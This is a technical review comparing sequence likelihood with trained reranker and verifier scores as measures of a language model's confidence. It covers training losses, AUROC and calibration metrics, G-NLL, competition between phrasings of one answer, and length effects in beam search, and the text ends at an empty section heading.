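# Sequence likelihood and trained reranker scores as measures of confidence in a model's answer

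## The two scores and what it means to compare them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding procedure picks the next token from that distribution. The sequence likelihood of an answer is the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed those probabilities, and researchers often treat the result as a measure of confidence.

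A confidence score can also come from a second model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, using answers that researchers have labeled right or wrong. This model is called a reranker when it reorders a list of answers and a verifier when it judges answers one at a time; "trained scorer" covers both. Sequence likelihood measures how likely a model is to write an answer, while a trained score estimates whether the answer is correct. The two scores can disagree, for example, because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same correct answer.

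Comparing the two scores takes care because confidence has more than one use. A programmer with ten candidate fixes for one bug needs a score that ranks the best fix first. A hospital with one machine answer to each of a thousand questions needs a score that helps it decide which answers to discard. A score that works well for the programmer can work badly for the hospital.

### Sequence likelihood and beam search

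Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ an answer of $T$ tokens. The standard definition, as given by Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small to handle comfortably, so software adds logarithms instead:

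$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so likelihood and log-likelihood rank answers identically. Each token adds a log probability of zero or less to the sum, so an extra token can never raise the total. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a likelihood of 0.35, and forty give 0.015.

Length-normalized likelihood removes this automatic penalty by taking the $T$-th root of the product, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, so both answers in the example above now score 0.9. Its logarithm is the average token log-probability, and its reciprocal is perplexity, another common measure. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) use length-normalized likelihood in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* and call it "response probability".

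Normalizing by length can reverse a ranking. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a higher total likelihood than twenty tokens at 0.9 (0.33 against 0.12), but a lower normalized likelihood. Neither form is correct in principle. The total penalizes length, and the average can hide one very doubtful token among dozens of near-certain ones. A claim about "likelihood" therefore means little unless readers know which form it refers to.

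Comparing answers requires more than one. Greedy decoding yields a single answer by taking the most probable token at every step, while beam search keeps $K$ partial answers. *Fix Bugs with Transformer through a Neural-Symbolic Edit Grammar* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a system for repairing faulty programs, describes beam search with $K = 5$. At each step, the search extends every partial answer by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the running sum, and keeps the $K$ extensions with the highest sums. It stops at an end marker or a maximum length.

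An example with $K = 2$ shows how beam search differs from greedy decoding. Suppose the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.5, "The" with 0.4 or "Lyon" with 0.1. Beam search keeps "Paris" and "The". If the answer ends after "Paris" with probability 0.6, its total probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If "capital" follows "The" with probability 0.9, the partial answer "The capital" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and ranks first. Greedy decoding would have dropped "The" at the first step. Beam search can still miss the most probable answer, because it permanently discards any partial answer that falls out of the top $K$.

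The result is a list of $K$ different candidate answers, each with its likelihood. Random sampling also produces a list, but with repeats. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per question from a small Gemma model on 2,000 trivia questions and found that 30 to 50% of the short answers were duplicates.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that beam search, although it looks for high-likelihood sequences, often produced outputs with much lower total log-probabilities than other decoding methods did, especially for the Qwen models. The paper attributes this to the greater length of beam search's outputs. Many implementations also adjust the score for length during the search, as Hu and colleagues did, so the score that guides the search may not be the plain product of the token probabilities.

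The likelihoods on a candidate list sum to less than one, because the model gives some probability to answers that are not on the list. Fadeeva and colleagues divide each likelihood by this total to get weights that sum to one. This keeps the proportions but loses the total, so candidates at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 get the same weights (0.50, 0.33 and 0.17) as candidates at 0.0030, 0.0020 and 0.0010. The totals vary a great deal between questions. For about 23% of the trivia questions, the ten-answer list held more than 84% of the model's probability. Trained scorers can lose the same kind of information through their training loss.

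### Training a scorer

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, describe a typical training procedure. For each mathematics problem in the training set, they sampled 64 solutions from a generator and labelled each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. They then trained a small network to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. To check the labels, they had a language model with access to the reference answers review every solution that the automatic comparison had not accepted. It changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, nearly all from wrong to right.

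The candidates used to train a scorer usually come from the generator whose outputs it will later score. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a verifier trained on 16 candidates for each of about 7,300 competition problems, sampled the same way as in deployment. Hu and colleagues trained their scorer on beam-search lists. Both scorers were trained on labeled examples of the generator's own mistakes, whereas a generator trained only to reproduce correct texts gets no such examples.

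The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, determines what the finished score means. Let $s$ be the raw score of an answer, any real number, and let $y$ now stand for its label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A pointwise loss treats every answer separately. It turns the raw score into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and applies binary cross-entropy:

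$$L_{\text{point}} = -\,y \log \sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr).$$

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, note that this loss reaches its minimum when $\sigma(s)$ equals the true probability that the label is 1. A candidate's output can therefore be interpreted without comparing it to those of other candidates. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, rely on this to use one output both to pick the best of many solutions and to estimate how likely that solution is to be right.

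A listwise loss treats the candidates for one question together. It passes their raw scores through a softmax,

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{list}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \log q_i,$$

where $C$ is the number of right candidates on the list. The idea predates large language models: *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) applies a loss of this kind to lists of candidate translations. Hu and colleagues use it for their program fixes, after dividing the raw scores by 0.5.

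The $q_i$ always sum to one, even when every candidate is wrong. If three wrong answers have raw scores of −4, −5 and −6, a pointwise scorer would report probabilities of 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a wrong answer gets 0.67 only because the other two scored lower. Training doesn't correct this, because a list without a right answer contributes nothing to the loss. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their rerankers only on programs for which beam search had found a correct fix. Such training excludes the questions on which the generator fails completely, which a cautious user would most like to catch.

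Adding a constant $c$ to all of one question's raw scores also changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = q_i.$$

*RD-Suite* (2023) makes the same point by rewriting the softmax loss so that only differences between scores appear. Raw scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same loss as −4, −5 and −6. The training objective does not tie the level of the scores on one question to the level on another, so comparing a raw score of 3 on one question with a raw score of −4 on another need not be meaningful.

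The softmax does not recover the missing level either. Bai and colleagues show that the listwise loss is lowest when each $q_i$ equals the candidate's probability of being right divided by the sum of those probabilities over the list. If three candidates have true probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the ideal listwise scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The ideal scores are the same if the true probabilities are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03.

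The pairwise loss, which Li and Zhu prefer, has the same limitation. It sums $\log(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$ over every pair of a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ to the same problem, so it too depends only on differences between scores. A problem whose candidates are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the loss.

Such scores may still work between questions. One network produces all of them, so their levels may be roughly comparable. Softmax scores can also help indirectly, because a list on which no candidate stands out has a low top score, and such lists may come from harder questions. But the training objective doesn't ensure either effect, so one has to measure how well the scores work between questions.

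These losses can rank candidates better than a pointwise loss. Li and Zhu trained the same network with each loss on grade-school mathematics problems. The pairwise version picked a correct solution out of eight for 85.9% of problems and the pointwise version for 83.9%. On harder competition problems the figures were 66.9% and 66.6%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Bai and colleagues, working with search results, found that the listwise loss ordered documents better than the pointwise loss on two of three datasets, but its scores were useless as probabilities. Adding a pointwise loss to a modified listwise loss gave the best order on all three, with calibration close to or better than that of the pointwise loss alone, so the trade-off between good order and meaningful scores depends partly on how the loss is designed.

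### Three jobs and how to measure them

Within-question ranking means placing right answers above wrong answers to the same question, which is necessary for choosing from a list of candidates. Across-question ranking means placing questions answered correctly above those answered wrongly, given one answer per question. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 70% should be right.

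The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The value depends on which pairs of answers are compared. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the first question, nine answers are right and all ten get a score of 1. On the second, one answer is right and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9. Within each question the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are tied, so the score can't help choose between answers to the same question.

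Zhou and colleagues isolate within-question ranking by computing AUROC separately for each question with both right and wrong answers, then averaging the results. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead pool all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which gives more weight to questions with an even mix of the two. One can measure across-question ranking by computing AUROC over the one answer a system returned for each question. Zhou and colleagues use a similar measure, checking whether questions with a higher average score also have a higher share of right answers.

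Calibration has its own standard measure, expected calibration error or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

If a group of answers has a mean confidence of 0.8 but only 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.2. A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

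Real scores show milder versions of this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal statements of confidence, a consensus measure based on its behaviour, and a signal from its internal states. The three ECEs ranged from 0.036 to 0.043 and did not differ reliably. But the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of the verbal statements, meaning that accuracy differed more between its confidence groups. The ECEs were calculated on somewhat different questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison a little.

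Taubenfeld and colleagues found a sharper split across nine models and four datasets. Choosing among three of their confidence measures by ECE would have meant picking the one that was worst at selecting answers. Asking a model for a 0-or-1 verdict on its own answer gave the best ECE, 0.005, but ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of within-question pairs. Length-normalized likelihood had the worst ECE, 0.090, but ranked 59.0% of pairs correctly. The third measure was a version of P(True), which is usually the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for a 0 or a 1 instead and used the probability of the token "1" as the score. This version had an ECE of 0.030 and ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly.

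Across-question ranking matters most in selective prediction, where a system gives an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Four quantities describe the outcome:

- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers.
- Precision is the share of those answers that are right.
- Risk is one minus precision.
- Recall is the share of all the model's right answers that pass the threshold.

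Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a threshold accepts 50 of its answers, 45 of them correct. Coverage is then 50%, precision 90%, risk 10% and recall 75%. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces the risk–coverage curve, and a better across-question ranking gives a lower curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the ideal case. If overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking has no errors until coverage reaches $a$, and at any higher coverage $c$ its precision is $a/c$. In the example, a perfect ranking would have no errors at 50% coverage, because overall accuracy is 60%.

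Errors in labeling the answers affect all these measures. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that flipping each label at random with probability $p$ turns an AUROC of $A$ into $A(1-2p)+p$. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74. Random flips pull every AUROC toward 0.5 in the same way, so they don't change the ranking of competing methods, at least in large samples. Systematic errors can change the ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues could raise the share of comparisons in which perplexity ranked among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44.4% by picking the correctness check that favored it most.

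### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model has three candidate answers to each of three questions, A, B and C, and has returned candidate 1 to the user each time. Score X behaves like a listwise reranker, so its values for each question sum to one. Score Y rates each answer separately.

| Candidate | Correct? | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (returned) | right | 0.36 | 0.80 |
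| A2 | right | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| A3 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B1 (returned) | right | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B2 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B3 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| C1 (returned) | wrong | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| C2 | right | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| C3 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Within each question, score X ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC there is 1. Choosing the top candidate by X gives A1, B1 and C2, all right. Score Y reverses this order, so its AUROC is 0, and choosing by Y gives three wrong answers.

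The scores can also be used to decide which of the three returned answers to trust. A1 and B1 are right and C1 is wrong. Score Y ranks both right answers above the wrong one, with scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Score X ranks the wrong answer first, at 0.45, ahead of the right answers at 0.40 and 0.36. If a system gives only its highest-scoring answer, its risk is 0% under Y and 100% under X. If it gives the top two, the risk is 0% under Y and 50% under X. If it gives all three, the risk is 33% under both.

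Pooling all nine candidates would hide this. Score X has a pooled AUROC of 0.85 and score Y has one of 0.50, so X looks much better, even though it ranks the returned answers as badly as possible.

The across-question comparison uses the same returned answers for both scores. If each score were first used to select its own answers, those selected with X would all be correct, leaving no wrong answers to separate from right ones. A fair test has to hold the answers fixed so that an advantage in selecting answers isn't mistaken for an advantage in identifying which answers to trust.

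Real scores are less extreme, but they often lean toward Y. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, computed from next-token probabilities, on five reasoning models. For every model, each measure was better, averaged over three benchmarks, at telling questions apart than at telling apart answers to the same question.

### Why recalibration leaves the order alone

When a score is badly calibrated, the usual repair is to fit a correction on some labelled answers. Temperature scaling is the simplest. For a finished score $p$ between 0 and 1, it takes the log-odds, divides them by one positive number $T$ and converts back:

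$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

With $T = 2$, score Y's values for the returned answers change from 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.67, 0.55 and 0.40, which are less extreme but in the same order. The order stays the same for any $T$ and any set of answers because each step is a strictly increasing function, so if $p_1 > p_2$, then $p_1' > p_2'$. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves this for the two-outcome case, which covers any score for right against wrong. The top candidate, the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve do not change, and only the threshold needs a new value.

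Bai and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset before the sigmoid, to listwise scores for search results. ECE fell from 0.55 to 0.13 on one dataset and from 0.96 to 0.02 on another. The measure of ranking quality did not change to four decimal places.

The guarantee holds only if the correction is the same for all questions, is strictly increasing, and acts on the finished score. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a temperature inside a softmax over many classes can reorder examples, since the other classes affect the result. Listwise scores have the same weakness. For example, a list with scores 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a higher top score than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Halving the temperature inside the softmax changes the top scores to 0.51 and 0.63, so the second list now has the higher top score, although the order within each list is unchanged.

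Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, also breaks the condition because it creates ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that a version of it gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases. The guarantee covers picking an answer and thresholding scores, but not adding scores together. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each sampled answer's vote by its confidence. Rescaling those weights by a fitted temperature helped considerably, because a sum depends on how far apart the scores are.

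Improving the order of the examples requires a different score. In image classification, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but left the distance to the ideal accuracy–coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the examples, reduced that distance the most.

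## Why likelihood and correctness can agree or part

If a model assigns the answer "Paris" a sequence likelihood of 0.9, it would write exactly that string in about nine out of ten random samples. This likelihood is calculated without checking whether Paris is the right answer, so reading it as a 90% chance of being right requires assuming that the model's answers are right about as often as it would write them.

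Likelihood and correctness agree on many questions. People complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" far more often than with any wrong city, and a model trained to imitate their text learns the same preference. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) adds theoretical support for using likelihood by deriving it as a measure of uncertainty from the theory of scoring rules.

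### Deriving a confidence score from the zero-one score

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known, and here a lower score is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcomes come from.

Let $p_w$ be the distribution over answers to one prompt under the model in use, whose parameters are $w$. The same training data could also support other parameter settings $\tilde w$, some more plausible than others. Aichberger and colleagues draw an answer $y'$ from the model in use, apply a rule $S$ to each alternative model's forecast of that answer, and average over both. Adding and subtracting the score of the model in use splits the average in two:

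$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_{\tilde w},y')\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_w,y')\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_w}\bigl[S(p_{\tilde w},y')-S(p_w,y')\bigr].$$

The first term on the right measures how much the model's answers vary, and the second measures uncertainty about the parameters. The second term is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters, so the paper omits it, as most earlier work does.

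What remains depends on the choice of $S$. The logarithmic score, $-\log p_w(y')$, turns the first term into the entropy of the model's answers. Most earlier methods estimate that entropy, or a version of it that groups answers by meaning, from several samples. The zero-one score is cruder. It is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most likely string, $y^*$, and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is

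$$\sum_{y'} p_w(y')\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}\{y'=y^*\}\bigr) = 1-p_w(y^*).$$

This is the chance that a new sample from the model would differ from the model's most likely string, $y^*$. The negative log-likelihood $-\log p_w(y^*)$ ranks questions in the same order and is easier to compute, so Aichberger and colleagues use it as their measure.

This derivation doesn't refer to correctness. $1-p_w(y^*)$ would be the probability of an error only if the reference answer were a random draw from the model's distribution and only an exact match counted as right. Under those conditions, $y^*$ would be right with probability $p_w(y^*)$, and no other string would be more likely to be right. In practice, many strings can express the same right answer, and the same model both generates the answer and supplies the distribution used to judge it. The derivation also assumes that a model of this kind could represent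 the true distribution of text. Aichberger and colleagues themselves note that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data are consistently wrong.

Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching all possible strings. The paper instead uses greedy decoding and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

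G-NLL stands for greedy negative log-likelihood. It approximates the negative log-likelihood of the most likely string, and is never smaller than that value because the greedy string can't be more likely than the most likely one. It requires one pass of ordinary decoding and has no settings to tune.

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that a maximum is easier to estimate than an entropy. Their bounds imply that if strings within 0.5 log units of the maximum hold 30% of the probability, ten random samples are enough to come within 0.5 of the maximum log-likelihood 95% of the time. If log-likelihoods span 20 units, the same guarantee for entropy requires about 2,950 samples. These are worst-case guarantees, and the first weakens quickly for long answers, where no small group of strings holds close to 30% of the probability. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and strings of four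 tokens, greedy decoding nearly always came close to the true maximum, but all the strings had the same length, so the length problems described below couldn't arise.

The paper rejects length normalization because averaging dilutes the effect of the few tokens the model is unsure of. If a model gives a name a probability of 0.2, the name as a one-token answer scores 0.2 with or without normalization. In a sentence with 19 other tokens at 0.99 each, the product is still low at 0.17, but the normalized likelihood is 0.91, even though the model is just as unsure of the name.

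### Tests of G-NLL

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on trivia questions, elementary arithmetic problems and queries people had typed into Google. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Each model answered every question once as a short phrase and once as a full sentence. The comparison methods estimated entropy from ten samples per question, with a sampling temperature tuned on held-out questions.

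Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best rival. It came first in 13 of 18 settings. Three of its five losses were on the largest instruction-tuned model, the kind of model most people use. All these comparisons used one answer per question, so they measure how well likelihood ranks answers across questions and don't test whether it can choose between answers to the same question.

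The average also covers a wide range of results. For short phrases graded by a word-overlap rule, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.84. It was 0.70 to 0.73 when a language model graded the short phrases, and only 0.56 to 0.65 for full sentences, not far above guessing. Dropping length normalization raised AUROC in all 18 settings, by at most 0.015 for short phrases but by up to 0.12 for full sentences, as the example of the diluted name suggests.

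If the theory is right, a better search for the most likely string should give a better confidence score. This held on the trivia questions, where greedy decoding clearly beat random sampling and beam search did slightly better still. With full-sentence answers, however, AUROC fell for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.06, when beam search with five beams produced both the answer and its score. Part of the fall may come from the answers themselves, since the best rival method also lost about 0.02.

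Ielanskyi and colleagues, a group that includes all three inventors of G-NLL, later compared 14 confidence measures on question answering, averaging several models' grades of the answers. G-NLL ranked among the top three in 37.5% of comparisons, behind a length-normalized form of semantic entropy (entropy over meanings) at 56.2%. Using the grading method most favorable to G-NLL would have raised its figure to 68.8%. The comparison supports G-NLL as a baseline that takes little compute and is hard to beat by much, but not as the best measure of confidence. It also confirmed the case against length normalization, which hurt results in every task except detecting prompts whose words the researchers had shuffled.

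### One meaning, many strings

Suppose a model can phrase the right answer to a question in three ways, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, while a wrong answer has only one natural phrasing, with a probability of 0.30. The remaining 0.25 is spread over other strings. The model would give the right answer 45% of the time and this wrong answer 30% of the time, but a perfect search for the most likely string would return the wrong answer.

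Adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning corrects the choice. Aichberger and colleagues show that the zero-one derivation also holds for groups of equivalent strings, with uncertainty equal to one minus the probability of the most likely group. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.70 to 0.55. This version takes more computation, because forming the groups requires several samples and a way to judge which ones agree, and they do not test it. The next section covers whether models are calibrated over meanings.

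Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and studied it in multiple-choice questions, where the researcher supplies the answer options and the model only scores them. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase for much the same idea, so "puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

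Their remedy divides each option's likelihood by its likelihood after a short neutral prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}.$$

In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the words "the answer is", so its score is the ratio, 200. "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, so its score is 10. The ratio measures how much the question raises a phrase's probability, so a phrase is no longer penalized for being rare.

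On the largest GPT-3 model, the ratio had the best or joint-best accuracy on 10 of 16 test sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 33.2% with plain likelihood, 43.8% with length-normalized likelihood and 58.0% with the ratio. The ratio did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, where it scored 53.5% and normalized likelihood scored 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options in HellaSwag, which a weaker model had written. Those options read strangely, so the plain probability of the text helps identify them, and the ratio removes much of that information.

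To test whether competition between phrasings was the cause, the researchers reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. They measured how likely "the bar closed" was after each explanation, rather than how likely each explanation was after "the bar closed because". The same string is then scored for every option, so phrasings don't compete. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the explanation's log-likelihood from about −16 to −20 in the original format, making it about 55 times less likely. In the reversed format, both versions scored about −12.

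The accuracy figures are less striking than the example. Reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain likelihood for only four of the eight models. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the ratio reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between phrasings is the main reason plain likelihood falls short. Their results fit that explanation for some models, but the ratio seems to correct for something else as well.

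*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't change which option wins if the total probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.30, so the first option wins however that 0.10 is reassigned. In the earlier example, one phrasing of the right answer has 0.20 and the wrong answer has 0.30. The remaining 0.50 is larger than the gap of 0.10, so reassigning it could change the winner.

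The same splitting distorts comparisons between answers to different questions. A model may be 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer and put the whole 0.90 on "Yes". It may be equally sure of an explanation but split the 0.90 across ten natural phrasings, at 0.09 each. Ranking by likelihood puts "Yes" far ahead of any one phrasing of the explanation, although the model is equally sure of both answers.

### How length lowers the product

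Sequence likelihood falls as an answer gets longer, even when every token is nearly certain. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.60 and a fifty-token answer 0.08. This length penalty overlaps with the splitting of probability among phrasings, because the other 5% at each step goes to different continuations, many of which would not make the answer wrong. A longer answer has more places where another word would fit, so it has more alternatives that mean the same thing.

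The penalty can still help rank questions if long answers are wrong more often. Ielanskyi and colleagues included answer length alone as a confidence measure, and it ranked among the top three in 31.2% of comparisons, not far below G-NLL's 37.5%. Some of G-NLL's performance may therefore come from length, although the study did not separate the effect of length from that of token probabilities.

Normalization is the usual correction for the penalty, but researchers don't agree on why it works when it does. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it acts as a rough version of their ratio. Tokenizers tend to create tokens that are about equally common, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly tracks how rare the phrase is. Dividing by length would then partly correct for rarity. That is useful for choosing between fixed options of different lengths, and it is consistent with normalization having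 hurt G-NLL, where the task was to compare answers to different questions.

### Wider beams and empty translations

The length problem appeared in machine translation well before it appeared in chatbots. In older, phrase-based systems, a wider search typically found translations with higher model scores and better quality. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this did not hold for neural systems. They varied the width of the search, called the beam size, for eight language pairs and measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. As the beam widened, quality rose at first and then fell in almost every case. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. With length normalization, the best size was usually 30 to 50 and peak quality improved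 for five of the eight pairs, but even wider beams still lowered quality. Quality fell mainly because wide beams found shorter translations.

This became known as the beam search curse. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes an extreme case, a Russian–English system that lost more than 20 BLEU points when the beam size grew from 10 to 1,000. At the larger size, 37.3% of its translations contained no words. With a tuned bonus added for each word, the system scored 0.8 points higher at a beam size of 1,000 than the uncorrected system did at 10.

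Even a beam of 1,000 explores only a tiny part of the possible translations, so these results couldn't establish what the most likely translation was. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find it. Each added token lowers the log-likelihood, so once the search has a complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that already scores lower. The search takes its first cutoff from the beam search result, tries the end marker first at each step, and raises the cutoff whenever it finds a better translation. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences from news articles into German.

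| Search method | BLEU | Most likely translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most likely translation was the empty string for more than half of the sentences. This had gone unnoticed because beam search failed to find these empty translations. Even with a beam of 100, the search missed the most likely translation for 53.6% of sentences, and ordinary systems depended on such misses to produce acceptable translations. The problem was worse for longer sentences, and the empty string was the most likely translation for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. A stronger model reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8%.

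A 40-token translation with an average token probability of 0.8 has a likelihood of about 0.00013. If the model gives the empty string a probability of 0.001, the empty string is about seven times as likely as the translation, even though random sampling would produce an empty output only about once in a thousand attempts.

Excluding the empty string did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search often returned translations barely longer than that. Fixing the length helped. On the subset of sentences where this was feasible, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU when limited to the length of the beam search result, the same as beam search itself, and 37.9 when limited to the length of the human reference. Among translations of the same length, higher likelihood therefore did not lower BLEU. Exact search with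 length normalization scored 36.4, well above the 27.2 of plain exact search but slightly below beam search.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters and looked for the most likely response to each of 1,000 instructions. For the base model LLaMA, this response was empty in 70.7% of cases. Fine-tuning LLaMA on full responses reduced the rate to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, although other odd outputs remained, such as fragments of the prompt. Where LLaMA's most likely response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual request with a single answer.

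This last observation helps explain the uneven results of G-NLL, which is meant to estimate the likelihood of the most likely string. For short factual answers, that string is often a real answer, and greedy decoding has a good chance of finding it. For sentence-length answers, the most likely string may be empty or cut short, so greedy decoding may be useful partly because it doesn't find that string. No one appears to have tested this directly on the models that Aichberger and colleagues used.

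Later work has narrowed the beam search curse without removing it. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that deterministic methods generally work better for tasks with a narrow range of good outputs, such as translation, while random sampling works better for open-ended tasks. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, recommends beam search when output length is fairly predictable. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still uses beam search for translation and cites evidence that it suits large language models on that task. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing.

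Some of the newer failures have little to do with length. In *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), wider beams produced more output in the wrong language, which lowered BLEU. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports a related effect in the chat model Command R when prompts in one language asked for a reply in another. For non-Indo-European languages, the pass rate for replying in the requested language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with ten beams.

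### When the likely string is a mistake

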